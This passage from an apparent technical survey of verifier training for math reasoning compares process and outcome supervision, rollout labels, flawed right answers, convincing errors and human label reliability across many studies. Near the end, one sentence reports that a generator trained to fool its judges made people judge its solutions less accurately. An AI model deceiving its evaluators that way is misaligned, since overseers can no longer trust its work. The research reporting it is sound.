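Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between process and outcome supervision, using 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to scale, since PRM800K has about 80 times as many labels. The length of the solutions may also matter. A short GSM8K solution has few steps where the mistake could be, so a label that locates it adds less information.

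### What the location of a mistake teaches

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which step caused a bad result. Lightman and colleagues believe step labels work well because they make this problem easier. The two kinds of verifier learn differently from the same natural error, as the 20! solution shows.

| Steps | Are they right? | ORM target | PRM target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: plan to factor both numbers | Yes | 0 | Neutral |
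| 3: factor 200,000 | No | 0 | Negative |
| 4–14: factor 20! and say how to combine the factors | Yes | 0 | None |
| 15–16: combine the factors | Follow from the mistake | 0 | None |

Thirteen of the 16 steps are correct, but training lowers the ORM's scores for all of them. As with the GSM8K verifiers, only similar steps in successful samples can correct this, and a hard problem may have very few of those. If nearly every solution opens with the same two steps and only 10% of those solutions succeed, an ideal ORM would score that opening 0.1. A fatal mistake in the third step could then lower the score by only 0.1, while an ideal PRM's score would fall from 1 to 0.

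We can also measure the difference in bits. Learning that something with probability p is true provides log₂(1/p) bits of information. If 90% of the solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong provides only 0.15 bits. If its first mistake is equally likely to be in any of 16 steps, learning which step it is in provides another 4 bits, about 26 times as much. For most of the solutions in PRM800K, the researchers already knew from the final answer that there was a mistake, so they were paying labelers mainly to locate it.

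*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* challenges this argument by attributing any gap between the two kinds of supervision to imperfect algorithms rather than to missing information in outcome labels. But its theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Under that assumption, the 20! solution would get 13 points out of 16, and a learner could tell that most of it was sound. A final-answer label gives it 0, the same as a solution with no correct steps. The theorem therefore doesn't show that final-answer labels are as good as human labels for finding the first mistake.

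A verifier that learns to locate mistakes from step labels should do well on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K alone and tested it on this benchmark. On MATH problems, it found the first mistake in 48% of the faulty solutions and accepted 90% of the fully correct ones. On Omni-MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the figures were 30% and 86%. Its average score was 56.5 out of 100, compared with 38.9 for an ORM ten times its size, which had to judge each solution one prefix at a time. The comparison is a little unfair because the ORM wasn't trained to judge unfinished solutions. Even so, the gap is large enough that the smaller model very likely learned something about where mistakes are.

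Despite that ability, the smaller model did worse than a majority vote at choosing answers. When it picked the best of eight solutions by a Qwen model, its average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 64.9%, compared with 66.2% for the vote. This may be partly because accuracy is based on final answers, so a verifier gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer. Another possible reason is that PRM800K contains the mistakes of one GPT-4 model from 2023, and the Qwen model may make different ones.

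## Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer

A model asked to simplify 16/64 could cross out both sixes and write 1/4. The method is invalid but the answer is right, so a program that checks only final answers labels the solution correct. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a numerical coincidence, one of six kinds of flaw found in correct-answer solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model.

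Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are natural errors, and they could be very useful as negative examples because a verifier has to check the reasoning to reject them. But labels based only on the final answer mark these solutions as correct, which trains the verifier to accept them.

### When half the positive labels are wrong

Suppose a generator solves a hard problem by sound reasoning in 5% of its samples and reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in another 5%. If samples are labelled by final answer, half of those labelled 1 are flawed. When the verifier rightly gives one of these flawed solutions a score of 0.1, its cross-entropy loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. A score of 0.9 would be wrong but gives a loss of only about 0.1, so training pushes the verifier towards the wrong score. On an easy problem, where 90% of samples are sound and 5% reach the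 right answer by faulty reasoning, only one positive label in 19 is wrong.

A verifier that had learned these labels perfectly would score all ten solutions equally, so it would return a flawed one about half the time. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because the verifier's measured accuracy on the problem would still be 100%.

The more often a kind of faulty reasoning gives the right answer on other problems, the more a verifier learns to accept it, so the flaws that usually work are the most harmful. Crossing out shared digits nearly always gives a wrong answer, so a verifier would soon learn to reject it from other fractions. Mang and colleagues also found solutions that test a rule on a few cases and then state that it holds for every number. This probably works much more often, because competition problems often have a neat pattern. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time,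 the score that best fits the final-answer labels is about 0.8.

### Reasoning errors on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues measured how often right answers to grade-school problems rest on faulty reasoning. They compared systems built on the same 70-billion-parameter model. Some learned to imitate human-written solutions line by line, which is a form of process supervision. The most outcome-based system started from five worked examples, then trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For each system, the team took 200 problems it had answered correctly and had people check the solutions for major mistakes.

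| What the system learned from | How it chose among 96 samples | Wrong answers | Flawed solutions among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
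| Its own solutions with the highest ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

With a majority vote, the two kinds of training gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the outcome-based system had nearly twice as many flawed solutions among those with right answers. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is the average of the two raters' rates. Both found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%.

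One of the flawed solutions suggests why raters might disagree. The problem was to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The system correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 to get 12, but explained the last step by writing that "there are 2 days in a day". A strict rater would reject that line, but a lenient one might treat it as a wording mistake.

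Using the ORM to choose solutions cut the flawed share from 11.4% to 4.4%, almost as low as with the PRM. This is surprising because the ORM's labels don't distinguish between sound and flawed solutions with the same answer. Its judgements matched human step labels on 85% of steps, but matched final-answer labels, the kind used to train it, on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is simpler for an ORM to recognise correct steps than to work out the final answer internally and compare.

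The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Every correct opening step of a failed solution has an outcome label of 0. An ORM that can't predict the failure will score that step highly, so its score will match the human label rather than the outcome label, even if the ORM can't detect flaws. The fall to 4.4% is more convincing because it concerns only solutions with right answers.

Uesato and colleagues warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to the right answer. If so, most positive labels on GSM8K are clean, and the verifier learns from the many problems on which bad reasoning produces a wrong answer. The outcome-based system may show what happens when positive labels are less clean. More of its right answers came from flawed reasoning, and an ORM trained on its samples cut the rate of such answers by only about a third, from 19.8% to 12.4%.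 But the raters disagreed enough that chance could have had a large effect on these figures, and the system may simply have produced fewer sound solutions to choose from.

### One set of solutions, three sets of labels

Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner test on the harder MATH problems. They sampled up to 200 solutions per problem from a small generator and labelled the same solutions in three ways. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used their large PRM instead. They counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and a solution as correct only if every step passed.

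If the large PRM judges correctly, the three methods produce these labels:

| Solution | Answer checking | Large PRM, whole solution | Large PRM, each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, with the right answer | Right | Right | All right |
| Faulty third step, but the right answer | Right | Wrong | Right, right, wrong |
| Faulty third step and a wrong answer | Wrong | Wrong | Right, right, wrong |

Small verifiers trained on each set of labels chose among 500 solutions to each test problem. Step labels worked best at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second, noticeably ahead of answer checking.

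Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of whole-solution label to flawed solutions with right answers, which only the large PRM can mark wrong. The gap is striking because the test counted final answers, so the verifiers trained by answer checking did worse even though they had learned to predict exactly what the test measured. The large PRM must also have passed some solutions with wrong answers, which answer checking doesn't do when the key is right, but the benefit of its labels evidently outweighed those mistakes. Some of the benefit may have come from the larger model's general mathematical skill, which the experiment can't separate from its treatment of flawed solutions with right answers.

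The same PRM supplied both the whole-solution labels and the step labels, so the remaining gap between them shows the value of knowing where the mistake is. Lightman and colleagues consider this the fairer comparison of outcome and process supervision. They think MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, so comparing step labels with labels from answer checking would make outcome supervision look worse than it would in other domains.

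### Judging a step by what follows it

*Math-Shepherd* introduced a way to label steps without a large PRM trained on human labels. It needs only an answer key and a second model, the completer, which continues the solution from a given step to a final answer. The method runs eight of these continuations, called rollouts, from every step, and the step's value is the share that reach the right answer. This share can serve as a soft label. A hard label instead counts the step as right if at least one rollout succeeds.

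Both labels measure the completer's prospects from a step, which can differ from whether the step is true. Here are two possible steps in the Jeff and Brad problem, with made-up rollouts:

| Step | Is it right? | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brad gets x and Jeff gets 4x, so 5x = 100 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |
| Brad gets 100/4 = 25 dollars | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | Right |

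After the first step, the completer divides 100 by 5 incorrectly every time. After the second step, in two rollouts, the completer finds that Jeff's remaining 75 dollars is only three times Brad's share, so it starts again and reaches 80.

Running more rollouts from each step doesn't make the labels reliable. Suppose the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time. At least one of eight rollouts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the step's hard label will then be "right". On a harder problem, suppose the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a correct step. All eight rollouts will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the hard label will then be "wrong". With 64 rollouts, the correct step would be labeled "right" 96% of the time, and the wrong step 99.9% of the time. As the number of rollouts grows, the soft labels would approach 0.05 for the correct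 step and 0.10 for the wrong one, so the wrong step would score higher.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on rollout labels, on labels from a model judge, and on the human labels in PRM800K. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labelled the same 860,000 solutions that the researchers had labelled by rollouts. They tested the PRMs on choosing the best of eight solutions and on the error-finding benchmark ProcessBench.

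| Source of the step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the better a PRM was at finding errors, the worse it was at choosing answers. The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, but Zhang and colleagues plausibly attribute their direction to the fact that this metric doesn't reward a PRM for rejecting flawed solutions with right answers.

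A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data identified the error in 3.8% of the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer, averaged over four problem sets. The same base model trained on PRM800K identified it in 38.2%. Rollout labels can hardly teach a verifier to catch these errors, because a completer given a flawed partial solution that is heading toward the right answer will often reach that answer.

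The human labels are for different solutions, so only the comparison between rollouts and the model judge isolates the effect of the labels. The PRM trained on rollout labels scored higher than the one trained on the judge's labels on GSM8K (74.0 against 60.9), but much lower on the difficult Omni-MATH problems (19.8 against 36.1). It accepted only 54% of the fully correct Omni-MATH solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. One would expect this if correct steps in hard problems often had no successful rollouts.

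Zhang and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which removed about 60% of the data. A PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and clearly better than one trained on all the rollout labels. They later used this filter to build a 7-billion-parameter PRM, which found the error in 53.9% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

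The filter probably discards most flawed solutions that reach the right answer, without correcting their labels. When the judge finds the flaw, the rollouts usually don't confirm it, because they tend to reach the right answer anyway. When the judge misses the flaw, both methods may pass the solution, which then stays in the training set labeled correct. The improved PRM must therefore have learned to catch these flaws largely from similar mistakes that led to wrong answers.

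### How often are right answers flawed?

Published rates range from about 1% to well over half, largely because researchers count different things as flaws. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50 to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rest on flawed reasoning. The paper counts a solution as flawed if the solution scores below 0.8 on the paper's own measure of reasoning quality. On GSM8K alone, the rates are 44 to 63%, several times higher than most of the rates human raters found for the older model in 2022. The threshold probably marks many solutions as flawed that a person would accept.

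*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) studied much stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 looked for the first false step in every solution, and physicists did the same for about three quarters of the solutions. The lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step.

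But the argument for the answer failed in only two of those 24. In eight, the model made the mistake while exploring or later repaired it. Seven contained a false side claim, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the result. In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered that it falls, but justified this by saying that the amplitude decreases. So the rate is 16% if every false statement counts and 1.3% if only failures of the main argument do.

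The rate can be much higher on problems that invite shortcuts. Mang and colleagues gathered 32 questions that their 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Leading models of 2025 also produced flawed right answers on these questions: 4 of 29 for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These figures show that different models can take the same shortcuts, but not how often they do so in general, because the researchers chose questions known to cause trouble.

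Some of these shortcuts may come from memorised answers. Mang and colleagues use the term "miracle step" for a sudden jump to the right answer that the preceding reasoning doesn't support. They asked the 4-billion-parameter model for answers without any reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest replies to each problem. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. The researchers suspect that the model had often memorised the answer. If so, well-known problems with published answers, which are the easiest to label automatically, would be especially likely to produce false positive labels.

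In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people checked solutions step by step and could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer. For a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose as the problems got harder. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend when they checked a smaller model's solutions by hand. A label of "right" is therefore least reliable on the harder problems that a strong generator needs.

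Wang and colleagues also found that sampling more solutions didn't eliminate flawed reasoning. They counted many more problems as solved when any sample could supply the right answer than when a verifier had to choose one sample, but a much larger share of the right answers came from flawed reasoning. This count is the usual upper bound for best-of-N, so a verifier that scores below it may sometimes be right to reject the only solution with the correct answer, because its reasoning is flawed.

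### Labelling without an answer key

One remedy is to have a strong model read each solution with the correct answer beside it, but this may not help it catch flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Seeing the answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points (confidence interval −20 to +3), even though the prompt had warned that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

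The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact location of the first error without an answer to consult. The models passed 98 of these solutions after seeing the false answer, but only two after seeing the true one. Such false confirmation can happen by accident, since 16 of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely came with a wrong or physically defective answer.

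*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used no answer key and put more computing power into checking. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32-billion-parameter model then checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was right. The researchers kept one written check that matched the vote on every step and trained a process reward model (PRM) to produce checks like it.

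This PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks and 66.4 for one trained on checks made with access to the correct answer. The lead over the last method is small, but even matching it without an answer key would be useful. Rahman and colleagues' explanation, which fits the physics experiment, is that a model that can see the correct answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution's answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong.

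The method can also work without a stronger model as the checker. When the checker was the same size as the generator, the PRM scored 65.1 with voting and 61.8 without. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter generator trained with rewards from a PRM that explains its judgements averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when the rewards came from answer checking.

To test the labels, Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps without seeing the model's verdicts. Single checks matched their marks on 76% of steps, and the majority vote of 16 checks matched on 89%. If the checks had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Some of the shortfall may be due to the researchers' own mistakes, but much of it probably comes from steps that the model misjudges the same way nearly every time. More votes won't fix those labels, so the verifier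 will learn to accept the wrong steps that the checking model most consistently marks as correct.

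## How convincing natural errors are

Lightman and colleagues report that their large PRM accepted a GPT-4 generator's counting mistake in a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one of each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. What is the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents? The generator counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges, called five of them favourable (one per colour), and answered 1/6. The right answer is 1/3, because after Alice's move Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour she picked, and he can return either one.

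The same PRM also accepted a much cruder error. A problem about dog walkers requires finding the nonzero x that makes (16 + 4x)/12 equal to (16 + x)/(12 − x). The generator moved a term to one side of an equation without removing it from the other, and answered 2. Substituting 2 into the fractions gives 2 and 1.8, so a person could see in seconds that the answer is wrong.

How convincing an error is depends on who or what checks it. So far, "convincing" has meant that the current verifier scores the error highly, so training on it provides a strong signal. A stronger verifier, or one with different training, might catch the same error easily and could then label it. A person might catch an error that both models accept, or miss one that both catch, which limits how good human labels can be. Experiments on choosing training data measure how convincing errors are to the current verifier, tests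 of many models on each other's work measure how convincing they are to other models, and comparisons of independent human judges measure how convincing they are to people.

### Choosing errors that the current verifier accepts

To build most of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues went through this cycle ten times:

1. Sample N solutions to each problem from the generator.
2. Score them all with the current best PRM.
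3. Keep those with a wrong final answer and rank them by score.
4. Send the K highest-scoring ones to the labellers, counting K either per problem or across the whole dataset.
5. Retrain the PRM on the latest labels.

If 2% of a generator's samples are wrong solutions that the PRM scores highly, labelling 100 random samples would yield about two of them. Sampling 1,000 solutions and labelling only the 20 highest-scoring wrong ones could yield 20, with a fifth as many solutions to label. The extra 900 samples require only computing time, which is much less expensive than the labellers' time.

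This method also tends to select correct solutions that the answer key marks wrong, because they have a "wrong" answer and a high score, just as convincing errors do. If ten of the 1,000 samples were like this, a good PRM would rank them near the top, and they could fill half of the 20 places. Lightman and colleagues found that grading errors sent some correct solutions to their labellers. This wastes labellers' time but does little other harm, because they can mark every step as correct.

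### A 2.6-fold gain

Lightman and colleagues tested this selection method on small models, again using their large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 samples per problem. In each training set, 80% of the selected solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The other 20% were the highest-scoring of the remaining solutions, whether right or wrong, which kept the set from consisting almost entirely of wrong answers. The researchers then trained new small PRMs on the labelled solutions.

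They judged these PRMs by how often each one picked a right answer from 500 samples, and compared them with PRMs trained on randomly chosen solutions. From the slopes of the two trend lines, they estimated that selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

That saving is useful, but much smaller than the made-up example might suggest, where each labelled solution was 50 times as likely to be a convincing error. One reason is that a verifier also learns from the correct steps and plainer mistakes in the other random solutions, especially when it has had little training data. Another is that the PRM that selected solutions was trained on only one solution per problem, so some errors it rated highly may have been easy to detect for the better-trained PRMs that learned from them.

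If both the small PRM and the large one accepted an error, it was marked as correct in the training data, even though the final answer was wrong. The two-bags mistake is the kind of error that could have been mislabeled this way. The experiment therefore measures the value of errors that a weak verifier accepts but a stronger one rejects. Careful human labels might have produced a larger gain, since they would have made the most convincing errors negative examples too.

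With 200 selected solutions per problem, the largest amount tested, the PRM did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation is a lack of diversity, since 200 is a large part of a pool of 1,000. The pool may also have run out of convincing errors. Under the 80% rule, 160 of the 200 must be wrong, but if the generator solves a problem 90% of the time, the pool has only about 100 wrong solutions. Even on a harder problem, if 2% of samples are convincing errors, the pool has only about 20 of them, and finding 160 would take about 8,000 samples. Retraining the small PRM during collection might have helped it find new convincing errors, but that process was unstable and brought no improvement.

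### Stronger generators make subtler mistakes

Selection can only yield convincing errors that the generator already makes. A stronger generator makes fewer errors overall, but more of them are convincing. Zhou and colleagues measured this with 15 models, from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, using each as both generator and verifier. Every model wrote 64 solutions to each problem in 12 benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

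As described earlier, one verifier rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions to mathematics problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. In all three subject areas, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. The trend also held for two Qwen3 verifiers that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. The verifiers accepted more of the stronger generators' correct solutions as well, but that increase was small. Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often the 15 main models caught wrong solutions, so the generator's skill seems to matter more.

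The earlier finding that surface-level errors become rarer as generators improve is based on GPT-4.1-mini's check of 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, mistakes in basic arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. In the researchers' case studies, a strong generator would miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looked out of place. Some of the decline could be due to GPT-4.1-mini overlooking more of the strong models' arithmetic mistakes, but the case studies suggest that much of it is real.

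The difference in rejection rates greatly affects how much filtering helps. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B gets 30% of problems right, Qwen3-32B gets 80%, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions from either. At the rejection rates above, filtering raises the share of correct solutions from 30% to 55% for the weak generator, but only from 80% to 81% for the strong one.

A verifier trained on a weak generator's mistakes may never have to learn to look for a missing case. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they only prompted their verifiers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on weak generators' answers to mathematics problems, and all of the judges did worse on stronger generators' answers. Training on the stronger generators' answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by up to 7.6 percentage points.

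### Frontier models' own mistakes

*Hard2Verify* tests verifiers on errors that some of the best models of 2025 made while attempting olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions, most of them to open-ended problems such as proofs. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps and found 780 wrong, including any that lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

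The benchmark covers 29 verifiers. These seven show the range:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker general models fail by approving almost everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. A 36-billion-parameter verifier from ByteDance approved the step without mentioning the gap.

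Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger version of Zhang and colleagues' improved PRM, is the only verifier in the table trained specifically to score steps. Its 22% is a slightly unfair measure, because PRMs usually learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, whereas *Hard2Verify* also requires them to reject every later step that depends on that mistake. Finding the first mistake is a fairer test, but the model's score on that task fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. It flagged at least one step in 78% of the flawed solutions but found the first mistake in only 28%. It also flagged a step in 44% of the fully correct solutions, so many of its apparent catches in flawed solutions were probably false alarms.

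The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 doesn't measure the effect of stronger generators alone, because *Hard2Verify* also has harder problems, more proofs and stricter marking. A comparison within the benchmark avoids most of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three generators, with four fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models caught its mistakes most easily when acting as verifiers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' result.

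Newer models catch more of these errors. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each *Hard2Verify* solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught about 90% of the wrong steps, but the figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 79% because pooling eight runs also combines their false alarms. The paper also introduces a method in which the model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own assumptions and conclusion, and then checks each module separately. This method produced 28% fewer false alarms than the pooled runs.

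The same researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on AI-written proofs of research problems that no leading model could solve when the problems were released. Mathematicians had refereed the proofs and found 24 errors in 13 of them, while three were essentially flawless. A single run with a direct prompt found 54% of the errors. Further runs added almost nothing, which suggests the model missed the same errors each time. Checking the proofs in modules found 66% of the errors with one run and 71% with more. With 24 errors in total, each one changes these figures by about four points. The test may also leave out some of the most convincing errors, because Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed.

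### When the checker makes the same mistake

An error can convince a model because the model would have made it too. Zhou and colleagues noticed that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the result with the solution they are judging. If a verifier makes the same mistake as the generator, it will find that its answer matches the generator's.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on 5,062 proofs by six models, then measured how often four of those models agreed with the verdicts.

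| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Accuracy on the other three models' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 80.6–91.6% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 83.1–86.9% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 84.8–87.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4% | 79.1–81.9% |

Three of the four did worst on their own proofs. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but other studies found the same pattern. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on o3 that made errors on 28.9% of o3's proofs, a higher rate than on any other model's. On *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst at catching Gemini's mistakes, so shared blind spots can't fully explain that result.

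*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models get stronger, they get worse at checking their own work and better at checking work from other model families.

A verifier often starts as a copy of its generator, as in the GSM8K experiments. The generator's mistakes are then likely to be convincing to the new verifier, which makes them good negative examples if the labels are right. If the same model also labels the mistakes, however, it will tend to mark them as correct. A model from another family is a better labeller, and it may not need to be stronger.

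### What people miss

Human labels are only as good as people's ability to find the mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues had two people judge about 10% of their proofs independently, and the two agreed on 90.4%. If each judge errs at the same rate p, and independently of the other, then

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives an error rate of about 5%. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked a mistake, and that can only happen with a flawed proof. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus are flawed. If every human error was an overlooked mistake, each judge passed about 9% of the flawed proofs.

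Even that figure could be too low, because when both judges miss a convincing mistake, they agree, and the calculation counts their verdict as correct. The judges were former olympiad contestants or people who had reached the last stages of selection for a national team, so less experienced labellers would probably miss more. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw a model's list of possible problems with each proof, and they reported that this helped them find errors.

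Whether a checker notices an error also depends on how long they spend looking. PRM800K's labellers had about 30 seconds to check a step, whereas the *Hard2Verify* annotators spent an average of 90 minutes grading a solution and reviewers spent another 63 minutes on it. Someone who misses a mistake in 30 seconds might find it in an hour, so a label of "correct" is less reliable when the checking was quick.

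Research-level proofs are even harder to judge. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians independently graded AI answers to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. The usual graders may be more reliable, since they know their own questions better. Still, a verifier trained on labels like these would learn from some judgements that another expert would reverse.

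An automatic grader can appear more reliable than it is when its grades are averaged over many proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared one with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The grader's and experts' average grades for each model correlated at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends having people check individual grades. An occasional wrong solution that convinces the grader barely changes a model's average grade, but best-of-N can select that solution.

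None of these models was trained to fool its judges. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a generator to do so, people judged its solutions less accurately as training went on.

A verifier can still learn a great deal about strong models' mistakes from imperfect human labels. Dekoninck and colleagues used theirs to train an 8-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. A majority vote over five runs raised accuracy to 88.1%, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%. The test proofs came from the same models as the training proofs, and the gain was smaller on proofs from other sources. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score only about 95%, and a judge that had learned to repeat the labellers' oversights could score higher.

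## How varied natural errors are

Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,500 problems, or 750,000 in all. A kind of mistake that appears in one solution in 10,000 would appear about 75 times in that data, but a kind that the generator never makes wouldn't appear even in ten times as many solutions.

Even the 75 examples may be less varied than their number suggests, because a particular misreading usually occurs only on problems whose wording makes it likely. Suppose the generator makes this mistake in 10% of its attempts at one problem in 1,000, and never on the others. The 75 examples then come from seven or eight problems, and a verifier could memorise the answers to those problems instead of learning to spot the misreading. Adding new problems would increase variety more than drawing extra samples on the old ones.

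A developer can also look for variety in the sampling settings, in other generators and in other subjects.

### Getting different mistakes out of one generator

Temperature strongly affects how often rare mistakes appear. At temperature T, a language model raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at temperature 1 the right number has a 99% chance of coming next and a wrong number has a 1% chance. At 0.7, the setting that Cobbe and colleagues used, the wrong number's chance falls to 0.14%, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.01%. A higher temperature makes such mistakes more frequent, but many of them will be random slips that a verifier learns to catch early on.

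The length of finetuning matters too. When Cobbe and colleagues finetuned a 6-billion-parameter generator for up to 100 epochs, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose fairly steadily. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attribute the fall to overconfidence, in which a model that sees the same data repeatedly settles on one way of solving each problem. This is why they stopped training the generator after two epochs.

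Two made-up problems show how accuracy can rise while coverage falls.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average | Problems solved at least once in 100 attempts (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short finetuning | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 1.99 of 2 |
| Long finetuning | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 1.10 of 2 |

Whether a generator solves a problem at least once is only indirect evidence of how varied its errors are, because it measures correct solutions. Still, a generator that has settled on one wrong approach to a problem will probably write much the same wrong solution if it is sampled 100 times. The verifier is then trained on the same mistake repeatedly, usually with no correct solution to compare it with.

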